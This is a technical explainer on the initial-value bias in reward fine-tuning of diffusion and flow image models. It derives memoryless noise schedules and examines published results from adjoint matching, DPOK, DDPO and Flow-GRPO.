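A single Gaussian also cannot show what happens when probability has to move between separate clusters, or modes. Tilting often requires such moves, even when the reward seems unrelated to them. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives a two-dimensional example with a mixture of two Gaussians and the reward $-x_2^2/2$, which favours points near the horizontal axis. Suppose the two modes have equal weight and unit variance, with one centred on the axis and the other two units above it. The tilt multiplies each mode's weight by the average exponentiated reward within that mode. This reduces the upper mode's share from 50% to 27%, and a larger reward weight would move it towards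 12%.

Moves like this are hard for a sampler that adds little noise early on. If the data have two narrow modes at +m and −m, then on the linear path the noisy data at time t form two clusters centred at ±mt with width 1 − t. These clusters separate at roughly t = 1/(1+m), which is 0.1 for m = 9. By then a sampler with constant $\sigma = 1$ has added noise with a variance of only about 0.1, while the starting noise had variance 1. The starting noise therefore mostly determines which mode a run ends in, and noise added later rarely moves the run to the other mode.

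In the example with noises A and B, changing the base model's probabilities of a good image from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the share of good images after fine-tuning from 74% to 54%, while the target stays at 90%. A larger reward weight would raise the share to 90%, but in a real model it would also tilt the distribution of images within each mode too strongly.

### Estimating the bias before training

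When the reward is weak, we can estimate the bias without assuming Gaussian data. For small r, the factor $1/Z(X_0)$, whose average given $X_1$ causes the bias, is close to $1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r(X_1)|X_0]$. Let $X_1'$ be the finished sample of a second base-model run from the same starting noise, with its own fresh noise along the way. Fine-tuning then behaves as if the reward were

$$r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[r(X_1')\,|\,X_1 = x\right].$$

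An image is favored only to the extent that it scores higher than the average image from the same initial noise. The bias removes a fraction of the intended gain in expected reward equal to the correlation between $r(X_1)$ and $r(X_1')$. In the Gaussian example this correlation is $\rho^2$ for a linear reward and $\rho^4$ for a quadratic one, which explains why the variance in the table approaches its target sooner than the mean.

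A developer could measure this correlation on a real image model before fine-tuning. They would generate pairs of images, each pair from the same starting noise and prompt, using the schedule intended for training, and score each image. The estimate is less reliable for strong rewards. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated loss is 64% of the gain, but the actual loss at a reward of ln 9 is 39%.

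### Constant schedules in published experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model under three schedules and plotted the results. The model converged to the wrong distribution with constant $\sigma = 0.2$ and constant $\sigma = 1$, and matched the tilted distribution with the memoryless schedule. The figure allows only a visual comparison because it gives no numerical distance between the distributions. It supports the theory in a case where the right answer is known, but gives little indication of the size of the error in large models.

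They also trained a text-to-image flow model with adjoint matching, using constant $\sigma = 1$ in place of the memoryless schedule. The reward was the ImageReward score times 12,500. The table compares that run with three memoryless runs from the same paper. In each row, the model generated its test images with the same schedule it was trained with. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured in the features of the DreamSim network.

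| Training run | ImageReward | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 1$, weight 12,500 | 0.009 | 29.18 | 20.75 | 41.33 |
| Memoryless, weight 12,500 | 0.882 | 30.62 | 24.95 | 34.50 |
| Memoryless, weight 1,000 | 0.550 | 30.36 | 24.12 | 40.89 |
| Memoryless, weight 12,500, only 250 iterations | 0.299 | 29.61 | 23.67 | 43.36 |

The difference in ImageReward between the first two rows is far larger than the standard errors, which are 0.077 and 0.058 over three training runs. With 200 steps, the base model scores about −0.86 under either the memoryless schedule or the ODE. Relative to that score, fine-tuning with $\sigma = 1$ raised the reward about half as much as fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule.

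Domingo-Enrich and colleagues attribute the low reward to initial-value bias. The third row gives this explanation some support, because the memoryless run with weight 1,000 has about the same diversity as the $\sigma = 1$ run but scores higher on every other metric. So the $\sigma = 1$ run does not look like a milder version of the same fine-tuning, as it would if the bias only weakened the reward evenly.

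Slow training could also explain part of the gap. The memoryless run was still improving between 250 and 1,000 iterations, and it reached 1.130 with a higher learning rate and a different momentum setting. Its score of 0.882 is therefore not the optimum of its objective, and there is no reason to think that 0.009 is the optimum for $\sigma = 1$. The theory describes only the optima, so a fairer test would train both models until their rewards stopped rising. Another test could keep $\sigma = 1$ and re-tilt the starting noise to see how much of the gap closes.

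The memoryless runs used a slightly altered schedule, because the exact one is infinite at t = 0. With the linear path and 40 steps, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues used $\sigma(t)^2 = 2(1-t+h)/(t+h)$, where h = 1/40. In the Gaussian example, this schedule with its matching drift leaves a correlation of about 0.02, so the alteration should add very little bias there.

One row of the ablation, for the $\sigma = 1$ model sampled with the noiseless ODE, is almost certainly a copying error and should not be used. It reports an ImageReward of 0.454. Its five scores and five standard errors are identical to those of the memoryless run with weight 1,000 under ODE sampling, and two separate training runs would not match to the last digit on all ten numbers. The row appears in both the preprint by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues and the version published at ICLR 2025. The comparison of 0.009 with 0.882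 does not depend on it.

### Why image scores cannot settle the size

None of these scores measures the distance between a fine-tuned model and the tilted distribution. Higher reward or diversity doesn't mean a smaller distance, since the tilted distribution has a particular average reward and a particular diversity, and a model can overshoot either. Computing the distance as a KL divergence would require image probabilities and the normalising constant $Z$.

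Strong rewards rule out the obvious workaround, which is to approximate the target by drawing images from the base model and weighting each by exp(r). A few images would end up with nearly all the weight. If the rewards of base samples are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s, then n weighted images are equivalent to only about $n\exp(-s^2)$ unweighted images from the target. That is one for every 8,000 drawn at s = 3, and one for every 70 billion at s = 5. In the ablation, the reward was 12,500 times the ImageReward score, so a 0.01 difference in score between two images changes r by 125.

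Likelihoods computed with the ODE can partly check for this bias. If a fine-tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, then $\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - r(x)$ is the same for every image x. Testing this requires calculating likelihoods under both models, which takes a lot of compute. It also requires that the fine-tuned model still give the right distribution when sampled with the ODE. Errors in the two likelihoods could hide a small bias.

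Later work has mostly measured the bias in solvable examples or evaluated image models by their scores. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) compares variants of the method on the image model SiT-XL/2. Of three schedules, including the memoryless one, a schedule proportional to $\sin^2(\pi t)$ gave both the best reward and the best diversity. According to the paper, only the memoryless schedule removes the bias in theory, but a good choice of noise matters more in practice.

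A noise schedule shaped like $\sin^2(\pi t)$ is zero at t = 0 and bounded everywhere, so the finished sample still depends on its starting noise. In the Gaussian example with a linear reward, this dependence always lowers the expected reward. If the same holds for SiT-XL/2, the schedule's higher reward must come from something else, such as easier optimisation or smaller errors from the finite number of steps. Those effects were apparently larger than the bias in that experiment. They could also explain some of the gap in the $\sigma = 1$ ablation, where the memoryless schedule did better.

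## How does a memoryless schedule remove the bias, and must it be that one?

A memoryless schedule adds so much fresh noise at the start of generation that the finished sample $X_1$ is independent of the starting noise $X_0$. The extra factor in the optimum is then the same for every image, so fine-tuning with a path-KL penalty reaches the tilted distribution. Many schedules do this, but only $\sigma(t)=\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ also produces a fine-tuned network that works in the usual samplers at any noise level, including the noiseless ODE.

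### Why independence is enough

With a fixed Gaussian start, the optimum of path-KL fine-tuning is $p_{\text{base}}(X_1)\exp(r(X_1))$ times an extra factor, the average of $\exp(V(X_0,0))$ given $X_1$. If $X_0$ and $X_1$ are independent under the base process, the value function is the same for every starting noise:

$$V(x_0,0) = -\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(r(X_1))\,|\,X_0=x_0\right] = -\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(r(X_1))\right] = -\log Z.$$

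The extra factor is then $1/Z$, which is exactly the normalising constant of the tilted distribution.

The other two accounts of the bias give the same conclusion. When $V$ is constant, the ideal starting distribution $\nu^*$ is the Gaussian, so no re-tilting is necessary. The optimal trajectories are the base trajectories reweighted by $\exp(r(X_1))/Z$, which depends only on where they end. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change the distribution of trajectories that lead to a given image, and at the optimum the path KL equals the endpoint KL.

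### Deriving the schedule

The easiest way to find a sampler with this property is to start from the opposite process, which turns data into noise. Let time run from t = 1 down to t = 0, and in each short step of length h shrink the current point slightly and add Gaussian noise:

$$X_{t-h} = (1-\kappa_t h)\,X_t + g_t\sqrt{h}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

We want this process to agree with the reference path, so that $X_t$ given $X_1$ is Gaussian with mean $\alpha_t X_1$ and variance $\beta_t^2$ at every time. The mean has the right value if $\alpha_{t-h} = (1-\kappa_t h)\,\alpha_t$, which gives $\kappa_t = \dot\alpha_t/\alpha_t$, the same $\kappa_t$ as before. The variance has the right value if $\beta_{t-h}^2 = (1-\kappa_t h)^2\beta_t^2 + g_t^2 h$. To first order in h, this requires

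$$g_t^2 = 2\left(\kappa_t\beta_t^2 - \beta_t\dot\beta_t\right) = 2\eta_t.$$

Anderson showed in 1982 how to run such a process backwards. The reversed process has the same noise, and its drift is the original drift with its sign flipped, plus $g_t^2$ times the score. Reversing the noising process therefore gives

$$dX_t = \left[\kappa_t X_t + 2\eta_t\,s(X_t,t)\right]dt + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\;dB_t.$$

The samplers introduced earlier have drift $v+\tfrac12\sigma^2 s$, which equals $\kappa_t x + (\eta_t + \tfrac12\sigma^2)\,s$. The two equations match when $\sigma(t)^2 = 2\eta_t$, so generation with this schedule is the noising process in reverse.

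Every sampler in the family has the same distribution as the noising process at each single time, but the memoryless sampler also has the same distribution over whole trajectories, which is the central point of Beyler and Bach's account in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*. In particular, it has the same joint distribution of $X_0$ and $X_1$. The noising process ends at $\alpha_0 X_1 + \beta_0\varepsilon$ with $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, which is pure noise independent of the data, so $X_0$ and $X_1$ are independent under the memoryless sampler too. Beyler and Bach illustrate the difference with data in two clusters. Under the memoryless schedule, a trajectory's cluster stays undecided until a window of time partway through generation, while under the ODE it is already determined at $t = 0$.

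For the linear path, the memoryless schedule is

$$\sigma(t)^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t}, \qquad\text{with drift } 2v(x,t)-\frac{x}{t}.$$

For the DDPM path, $2\eta_t = \dot{\bar\alpha}_t/\bar\alpha_t$, which is the noise the DDPM sampler already adds, so DDPM is memoryless. Flow models and DDIM usually generate without noise, so anyone fine-tuning them has to convert them to the memoryless schedule explicitly, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out.

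### Why the noise is infinite at t = 0

The noising process has to erase the image completely in a finite time. Each step multiplies what is left of the image by $1-\kappa_t h$, and if $\kappa_t$ were bounded, some of it would always remain. So $\kappa_t$ must grow without limit as $t$ approaches 0, and the added noise must grow with it to keep the total variance near 1.

The same thing happens to the starting noise when the sampler runs forwards. Near t = 0, the score is close to $-x$ and $\eta_t$ is close to $\kappa_t$, so the drift is close to $-\kappa_t x$, which is $-x/t$ for the linear path. Over each tenfold interval near 0, such as t = 0.001 to t = 0.01, this drift shrinks the existing point to about a tenth of its size while new noise replaces it. There are infinitely many such intervals between 0 and any later time, so no trace of $X_0$ is left.

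At the other end, the linear path has $\sigma(1)=0$, so the noise the sampler adds falls to zero as the image nears completion. The endpoint conditions on the path do not guarantee this on their own, although Domingo-Enrich and colleagues attribute it to them. For DDPM, $\sigma(1)^2$ equals the slope of $\bar\alpha_t$ at $t=1$, which can be positive. For example, if $\bar\alpha_t=t^2$, then $\sigma(t)^2=2/t$, which equals 2 at $t=1$.

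### A whole family of schedules gives independence

Proposition 1 of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describes every schedule that makes the process memoryless. Write $\sigma(t)^2 = 2\eta_t+\chi(t)$, where $\chi$ is the departure from the schedule just derived. The process is memoryless if and only if the quantity

$$\tfrac12\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{\chi(s)}{\beta_s^2}\,ds \;-\; \log\alpha_{t'}$$

grows without limit as $t'$ approaches 0, for every t between 0 and 1. (The printed condition puts this in exponential form. It also includes t = 1, where $\beta_t = 0$ and the integral can diverge without affecting independence.)

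The condition becomes simpler in terms of $\sigma$. Since $\eta_s/\beta_s^2$ is the derivative of $\log(\alpha_s/\beta_s)$, the same quantity equals

$$\tfrac12\int_{t'}^{t}\frac{\sigma(s)^2}{\beta_s^2}\,ds \;-\; \log\frac{\alpha_t\,\beta_{t'}}{\beta_t}.$$

Near t = 0, $\beta$ is close to 1, so this grows without limit exactly when $\int_0^t\sigma(s)^2\,ds$ is infinite. A schedule is memoryless if it adds infinite total variance just after the start.

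The noise and the matching score term together form Langevin dynamics, a random motion that settles into the distribution $p_t$ and gradually loses its dependence on where it began. The value of $\sigma^2$ sets the speed of this motion. An infinite integral lets it run for an unlimited time while $t$ is still close to zero.

| $\sigma(t)^2$, linear path | Total variance near t = 0 | Memoryless? | Tuned network works in any standard sampler? |
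|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | finite | no | no |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | finite | no | no |
| $(1-t)/t$ | infinite | yes | no |
| $2(1-t)/t$ | infinite | yes | yes |
| $2(1-t)/t+1$ | infinite | yes | no |

The second row shows that an infinite value at t = 0 is not sufficient, because $1/\sqrt{t}$ has a finite integral.

The third row belongs to the subfamily $\sigma(t)^2 = 2\lambda\eta_t$, which multiplies the variance by a constant $\lambda$. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) includes a lemma that these schedules are memoryless for $0 < \lambda \le 1$. The paper uses a smaller $\lambda$ to reduce the noise left in finished samples, and reports that this slows training.

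The lemma holds in continuous time, where a run can begin at exactly t = 0. If the run begins later, a schedule that satisfies the lemma can still leave the finished sample strongly correlated with the starting point. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example with the linear path, starting at t = 1/40, the length of one step in a 40-step sampler, gives a correlation of $0.026^{\lambda}$. This is 0.026 for $\lambda=1$, 0.16 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.69 for $\lambda=0.1$. With a linear reward, the bias reduces the intended shift by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, which is under 0.1%, about 3% and 48% respectively.

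### Why only one schedule works with every sampler

Developers usually want to generate images without added noise, since the ODE needs fewer steps. Theorem 1 of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shows that fine-tuning with the control objective must use $\sigma(t)=\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ if the model is to sample from the tilted distribution with an arbitrary noise schedule afterward, including zero noise.

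We can see why this schedule works from the trajectories. The optimum reweights each base trajectory according to its finished sample alone, so it does not change the distribution of earlier states given $X_1$. Under $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$, that distribution is the noising kernel, a Gaussian with mean $\alpha_t X_1$ and variance $\beta_t^2$. The fine-tuned process therefore has the marginals

$$p_t^*(x) = \int \mathcal{N}\left(x;\,\alpha_t x_1,\,\beta_t^2 I\right)p^*(x_1)\,dx_1.$$

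These are the marginals we would get by sampling from the tilted distribution and noising the samples with the original process. A flow model trained from scratch on tilted data would have the same marginals.

The optimal drift also has the form it would have in such a model. Since $p_t^*(x)$ is proportional to $p_t(x)\exp(-V(x,t))$, its score is $s^* = s-\nabla V$. Adding the optimal control $u^*=-\sigma\nabla V$ to the base drift gives

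$$\kappa_t x + 2\eta_t s + \sigma u^* = \kappa_t x + 2\eta_t\,(s-\nabla V) = \kappa_t x + 2\eta_t s^*.$$

So fine-tuning has replaced the old score with the score $s^*$ of the noised tilted distribution and changed nothing else. The corresponding velocity is $v^*=\kappa_t x+\eta_t s^*$, and every sampler in the family will use it to sample from the tilted distribution.

With any other schedule, the base sampler reverses a more complicated noising process. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues give its drift in noising time as $-\kappa_t x + (\tfrac12\sigma^2-\eta_t)\,s$, which contains the score of the base model's data unless $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$. Fine-tuning preserves this noising process, so it still depends on the base model's data even after the samples are tilted. Noising tilted samples with the standard process would therefore give different intermediate distributions from the fine-tuned model's.

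The published proof of Theorem 1 shows in a different way that the schedule $\sigma=\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ works. It derives one partial differential equation for the log density of the noised base distribution and another for that of the noised tilted distribution, then subtracts them. With this schedule, the result is the equation for the value function. The proof does not establish that this is the only schedule that works. A remark in the main text makes that claim, on the grounds that only this schedule preserves the relation between velocity and score.

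Under any memoryless schedule with value function $V$, fine-tuning changes the score of the marginals by $-\nabla V$. The ODE with those marginals has a velocity that differs from the base velocity by $-\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla V$. A standard network outputs either the velocity $v$ or the score $s$ and obtains the other from $v=\kappa_t x+\eta_t s$, so the change in velocity must be $\eta_t$ times the change in score. Wherever $\nabla V$ is not zero, this requires $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$.

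### What goes wrong with another memoryless schedule

The Gaussian example shows the size of the error. Take standard Gaussian data, the linear path and the reward $r(x)=cx$, so that the target has mean c. Train to the exact optimum with $\sigma^2 = 2\lambda\eta_t$, then put the resulting network into the standard sampler with $\sigma^2 = 2\lambda'\eta_t$. The finished samples have variance 1, as they should, and mean

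$$c\;\frac{2\lambda\,(1+\lambda')}{(1+\lambda)(\lambda+\lambda')}.$$

| Variance multiplier in training, $\lambda$ | Same schedule when sampling | $\sigma^2=2\eta_t$ when sampling | ODE when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $c$ | $0.89c$ | $1.33c$ |
| 1 | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| 1.44 | $c$ | $0.97c$ | $0.82c$ |
| 2.25 | $c$ | $0.85c$ | $0.62c$ |

Every entry in the first column is correct because all of these schedules are memoryless, but only the row for $\lambda=1$ is correct in every column. A developer who trained with half the usual variance and then switched to the ODE would overshoot the target by a third.

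The same formulas offer a way to avoid this error. For any memoryless schedule of this form, the ODE that produces tilted samples has velocity

$$v_{\text{base}} + \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\left(v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{base}}\right).$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ this applies three quarters of the learned correction, which brings the mean back from $1.33c$ to $c$, but every step then requires both the base and the tuned network. At $\lambda=1$ the base network cancels out, so only the tuned one is needed.

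### What does "must" mean?

The two results are easy to confuse, partly because of the original paper's wording. Its list of contributions describes $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ as "a unique noise schedule that completely removes the dependency" between noise and samples, although Proposition 1 gives a family of schedules that do so. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* attributes both the right endpoint and free choice of sampler to "a specific, so-called memoryless" schedule. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues distinguish the two results in a 2026 restatement. They say that many schedules are memoryless, and they single out $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$ because the tuned model then allows inference with any schedule.

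The "must" in Theorem 1 therefore applies only to a developer who keeps the Gaussian start, uses a path-KL penalty with a reward only on the finished sample, and wants a single network for all the standard samplers. A developer who will always sample with the training schedule can choose any member of the family, and one who re-tilts the starting noise doesn't need a memoryless schedule.

The theorem also assumes a perfect base model, continuous time and an exact optimum. These assumptions do not matter equally for the two results.

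The first result largely holds even when the base model is imperfect. If the network's score is somewhat wrong, the enormous noise near t = 0 will normally still erase the starting point, and the reweighting argument doesn't require an accurate score. Fine-tuning then tilts the distribution that the base model produces under the memoryless schedule. With an imperfect network, this differs slightly from the distribution that the ODE produces, so "the base distribution" can mean either one. The second result does depend on accuracy, because switching samplers requires the network's output to be a true score.

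In continuous time, a memoryless schedule requires infinite noise as t approaches 0, which no computer can add. Trainers have to alter the schedule near t = 0, which leaves a little memory of the initial value and can cause numerical problems.

Reaching the exact optimum matters most when switching samplers, because partway through training the network's output is generally not the score of any noised distribution. The ODE and the SDE can then sample from different distributions, even if the base model was perfect and the steps are infinitely small.

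### Training with noise and sampling without it

The text-to-image runs of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show such a difference. They trained one model for 1,000 iterations with the memoryless schedule and a reward weight of 12,500. With 40 sampling steps, its ImageReward score was 0.882 under the memoryless schedule and 0.778 under the ODE. The gap was nearly the same with 200 steps, where the scores were 0.869 and 0.766. The base model scored about the same under both samplers at 200 steps, so errors in the base model do not obviously explain the gap either.

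The most likely cause is incomplete training, since this run had not converged. The gap is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.05 to 0.06, but the ODE also scored lower with weight 1,000 and in all three runs of 250 iterations. It did better on other measures, with a ClipScore of 31.65 against 30.62 and a diversity of 37.24 against 34.50 at 40 steps.

Sheng, Zhao and colleagues studied this difference in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, where they define the reward gap as the absolute difference in average reward when the same fine-tuned network generates with the ODE and with the SDE used in training. Their noise level multiplies $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$, so level 1.0 is the memoryless schedule of Theorem 1, and levels 1.2 and 1.5 correspond to $\lambda=1.44$ and $2.25$.

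They first solve two one-dimensional examples with standard Gaussian data and the reward $-(x-1)^2$. The first adds noise without shrinking the data, and the second shrinks the data as it adds noise, as DDPM does. If noising runs for a time $T$, the gap is at most about $1/(2T)$ in the first example and falls exponentially in $T^2$ in the second. Both gaps vanish as $T$ grows, whatever the noise level.

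This seems to conflict with the table above, where training at level 1.2 and sampling with the ODE gives only 82% of the intended shift. The results differ because the two calculations put different limits on what fine-tuning can change. Sheng and colleagues penalise the endpoint KL and let training adjust only a single number, which shifts the data distribution. Every network they allow is the exact score of a shifted Gaussian after noising, so switching samplers is guaranteed to work. With a path-KL penalty over all possible controls, that guarantee holds only at level 1.0.

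For general models, a theorem bounds the distance between the two sets of samples, measured by how far one set must move to become the other. The bound is proportional to the noise level, and it also limits the reward gap if the reward changes at a limited rate. It does not shrink as the network improves, so it stays positive even for a perfect score, where the true distance is zero. As printed, the theorem also requires the noising drift to push points apart. The drift in DDPM and on the linear path pulls them together, so the theorem does not cover the models that most developers fine-tune.

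Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as an action. After 200 training steps on ImageReward, the scores were as follows.

| Noise level in training | ODE sampling | SDE sampling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.837 | 0.918 | 0.081 |
| 1.2 | 0.915 | 1.031 | 0.116 |
| 1.5 | 0.771 | 0.907 | 0.136 |

The base model scored 0.320, so most of the improvement remains after switching to the ODE. The gap grows with the noise level, but fine-tuning did not cause it. At level 1.2, the base model already had an ImageReward gap of about 0.15.

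In a longer run at level 1.2, with PickScore as the reward, the ImageReward gap fell from 0.160 to 0.020 over 1,400 steps. Sheng and colleagues conclude that gaps narrow as quality improves. This fits the scores the run did not train on better than it fits PickScore. The PickScore gap moved between 0.09 and 0.18 without a clear trend, though it was small compared with the total gain of about 1.6 points. By step 1,476 the model had collapsed, and the ODE's PickScore had fallen much further than the SDE's, to 17.0 compared with 18.9.

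They also fine-tuned the image model FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds noise in only some of the sampling steps during training. At level 1.2 the ODE scored higher than the mixed sampler, the reverse of the DDPO result. The gap shrank towards zero over 25 training steps.

The DDPO objective contains no KL penalty, so those runs have no tilted target distribution. They show that a model can keep a high average reward when the noise is switched off. Theorem 1 guarantees that the distributions agree, which is a stronger result because two samplers can have the same average reward and still produce different distributions of images.

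## Which fine-tuning methods in use carry the bias?

A method carries initial-value bias if it keeps the starting noise fixed, penalises KL along the trajectory, and trains with a sampler whose finished samples still depend on that noise. DPOK, an early reinforcement-learning method for diffusion models, meets the first two conditions but largely avoids the third, because its DDPM sampling is close to memoryless. Newer policy-gradient methods for flow models usually meet the first two, and can meet the third when they sample with few steps and little noise. The bias is a deviation from the tilted distribution that the KL term defines, so it doesn't apply to methods without that term.

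### Methods without a KL term

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, which makes the denoising steps that led to high-reward images more likely. Its objective is only the expected reward, so a model that fully maximized it would produce only the highest-scoring images, whatever noise it started from. ReFL and DRaFT, which differentiate the reward through the sampler, also increase the reward without a KL term. Practitioners stop training with all of these methods well before that extreme, and the result depends on when they stop.

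Even if training stops early, the starting noise can still influence the result. Suppose each update maximised expected reward, weighted by w, minus a KL penalty towards the previous model's trajectories. After k updates, the trajectories from each starting noise would be the base trajectories reweighted by $\exp(kw\,r)$ and normalised separately for each noise. This is the biased optimum of path-KL fine-tuning with reward weight kw. DDPO only approximates such updates, by limiting how far each update can change the probability of a denoising step.

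DDPO's sampler also allows little initial-value bias. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) presents it for flow models with the memoryless noise schedule, $\sqrt{2(1-t)/t}$ in this time convention. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), a related method for robot controllers, trains with a DDIM setting equivalent to DDPM and turns the noise off for evaluation.

That method can also fine-tune only the last few denoising steps, which saves time and memory. With a KL penalty, this would reintroduce the bias under any schedule, because the state at which fine-tuning begins would act as the fixed starting noise. In the Gaussian example with the linear path and the memoryless schedule, the state at t = 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 with the finished sample, so fine-tuning only the second half of generation would achieve half of the intended shift under a linear reward.

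### DPOK and the signal left in the noise

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a KL penalty that sums the KL divergences at each denoising step. The fine-tuned and pretrained models start from the same Gaussian noise, so this sum is the path KL. The sampler is a DDPM chain with fixed variances, so the process is memoryless in the continuous limit and the bias should be small. This is an inference from the theory, since the paper did not measure the bias.

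DDPM is memoryless only if the noising process erases the image completely. Fan and colleagues assume that the remaining signal is about zero at the last noising step, but Stable Diffusion's usual schedule leaves a little. The variance it adds per step rises from 0.00085 to 0.012 over 1,000 steps, with the square roots evenly spaced. Multiplying together one minus each of these variances gives $\bar\alpha \approx 0.0047$ at the last step, so the noisiest training image still contains the original with a weight of $\sqrt{\bar\alpha} \approx 0.07$.

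For unit-Gaussian data, that weight is also the correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample. With a linear reward, fine-tuning would fall about 0.5% short of the intended shift. In a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation would be about 0.20 and the shortfall about 4%. Using fewer sampling steps hardly changes these figures, because for Gaussian data the mean of each DDPM step is exact even when the step is long.

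Measurements by Anil and colleagues on a molecule generator suggest that the starting noise has little influence on the final sample under this kind of sampling. They ran generation part of the way, continued from the same partial state 100 times, and counted how often the finished molecule was stable. When a quarter of the steps were complete, the counts were close to what they would be if the partial state had no influence on stability. The starting noise can affect the molecule only through that partial state, so its influence on stability can be no greater. The experiment used one model and a binary reward, and did not involve fine-tuning with a path-KL penalty.

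### A different error in the KL gradient

DPOK has another source of error, which a memoryless schedule does not remove. Changing an early step affects which states the sampler visits later, and so how much KL it incurs there. Fan and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient to save computation, and report that training works well without it. The same error arises with the *Flow-GRPO* objective when trainers differentiate the KL penalty only at states they have already sampled.

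We can work out where such training would settle in continuous time, if the network could represent any control. The correct control takes into account both future reward and future KL cost. Without the dropped term, the control follows the expected reward alone:

$$u = \sigma\nabla W, \qquad W(x,t) = \mathbb{E}^u\left[r(X_1)\,|\,X_t=x\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}^u$ is an average over the fine-tuned process. Because W is an expected final reward, it has no average drift along that process:

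$$\partial_t W + b\cdot\nabla W + \sigma^2\|\nabla W\|^2 + \tfrac12\sigma^2\Delta W = 0.$$

Substituting $\varphi = \exp(2W)$ turns this into the equation for a conditional average under the base process, so

$$W(x,t) = \tfrac12\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\exp(2r(X_1))\,|\,X_t=x\right].$$

The resulting control is half the optimal control for twice the reward. With Gaussian data and a linear reward, this is the correct control. With unit-Gaussian data, the reward $-x^2/2$ and the memoryless schedule, the samples have a variance of $\tfrac12\ln 3 \approx 0.549$, whereas the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.5. This error is larger than the one the initial-value bias causes in the same example at constant $\sigma=1$, where the variance is 0.507.

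DPOK's published runs probably did not reach any such optimum. In the single-prompt experiments, the reward had 1,000 times the weight of the KL term, and training stopped after 20,000 generated images.

### Flow-GRPO and its noise level

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement-learning method that developers first used for language models. It generates a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group average. *Flow-GRPO* brought the method to flow models, with a KL penalty at each step. In this time convention, its noise schedule is

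$$\sigma(t) = a\sqrt{\frac{1-t}{t}},$$

where a is an adjustable noise level. This is the family $\sigma^2=2\lambda\eta_t$ with $\lambda=a^2/2$, so any positive a is memoryless in continuous time, and $a=\sqrt2$ gives the schedule $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$.

Flow-GRPO trains with only ten steps, however, so some memory remains. As a rough estimate, suppose that no noise enters before a time $t_0$ and that the sampler is exact afterwards. For unit-Gaussian data, the correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample is then

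$$\rho = \left(\frac{t_0}{\sqrt{t_0^2+(1-t_0)^2}}\right)^{a^2/2}.$$

The table gives this reference's own calculations for $a=0.7$, about half the memoryless level, and for $a=\sqrt2$. The last two columns show how much of the intended shift under a linear reward the path-KL optimum achieves at $a=0.7$, one for generation with the training noise and the other for generation with the ODE.

| First noisy time $t_0$ | Equal steps of that length | $\rho$, $a=\sqrt2$ | $\rho$, $a=0.7$ | Shift, training noise | Shift, ODE |
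|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 43% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 66% | 67% |
| 0.025 | 40 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 83% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 97% | 131% |

Memory fades so slowly at $a=0.7$ that getting the correlation below 0.1 would take about 12,000 equal steps. The ODE column also includes the error from training with a schedule other than $\sqrt{2\eta_t}$, which alone would produce 161% of the intended shift. The two errors act in opposite directions and happen to nearly cancel at 40 steps, but there is no reason to expect this for other data or rewards.

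The estimate is pessimistic for a real ten-step sampler because long steps near the noisy end shrink the current state more than the exact equation would. Simulating ten equal steps at $a=0.7$, with no noise in the first, gives a correlation of 0.40 and a loss of 16% of the shift. If the first step instead uses $\sigma^2=a^2/0.1$ as a finite substitute for the infinite value at t = 0, the correlation falls to 0.29 and the loss to 8%. A sampler that places more steps near t = 0 would also start adding noise earlier.

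Sampling could retain more memory of the initial value with real data than in this example. In a direction with standard deviation $\tau$, the expression inside the parentheses becomes $\tau t_0/\sqrt{\tau^2t_0^2+(1-t_0)^2}$. At $\tau=3$, $t_0=0.1$ and $a=0.7$, the correlation is 0.75. Separate modes can preserve still more memory, because a run may settle into one of them early.

GRPO also divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group, which gives a larger effective reward weight to prompts whose images all score about the same. Even with a memoryless noise schedule, GRPO would therefore not tilt every prompt's image distribution by the same multiple of the reward.

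Flow-GRPO can still raise rewards a great deal. In published results, it improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which tests whether an image has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. It also raised text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. These gains are weak evidence for or against the bias, because the trainers tuned the KL coefficient. As in the Gaussian example, a smaller KL coefficient can make up for lost reward without producing the right distribution.

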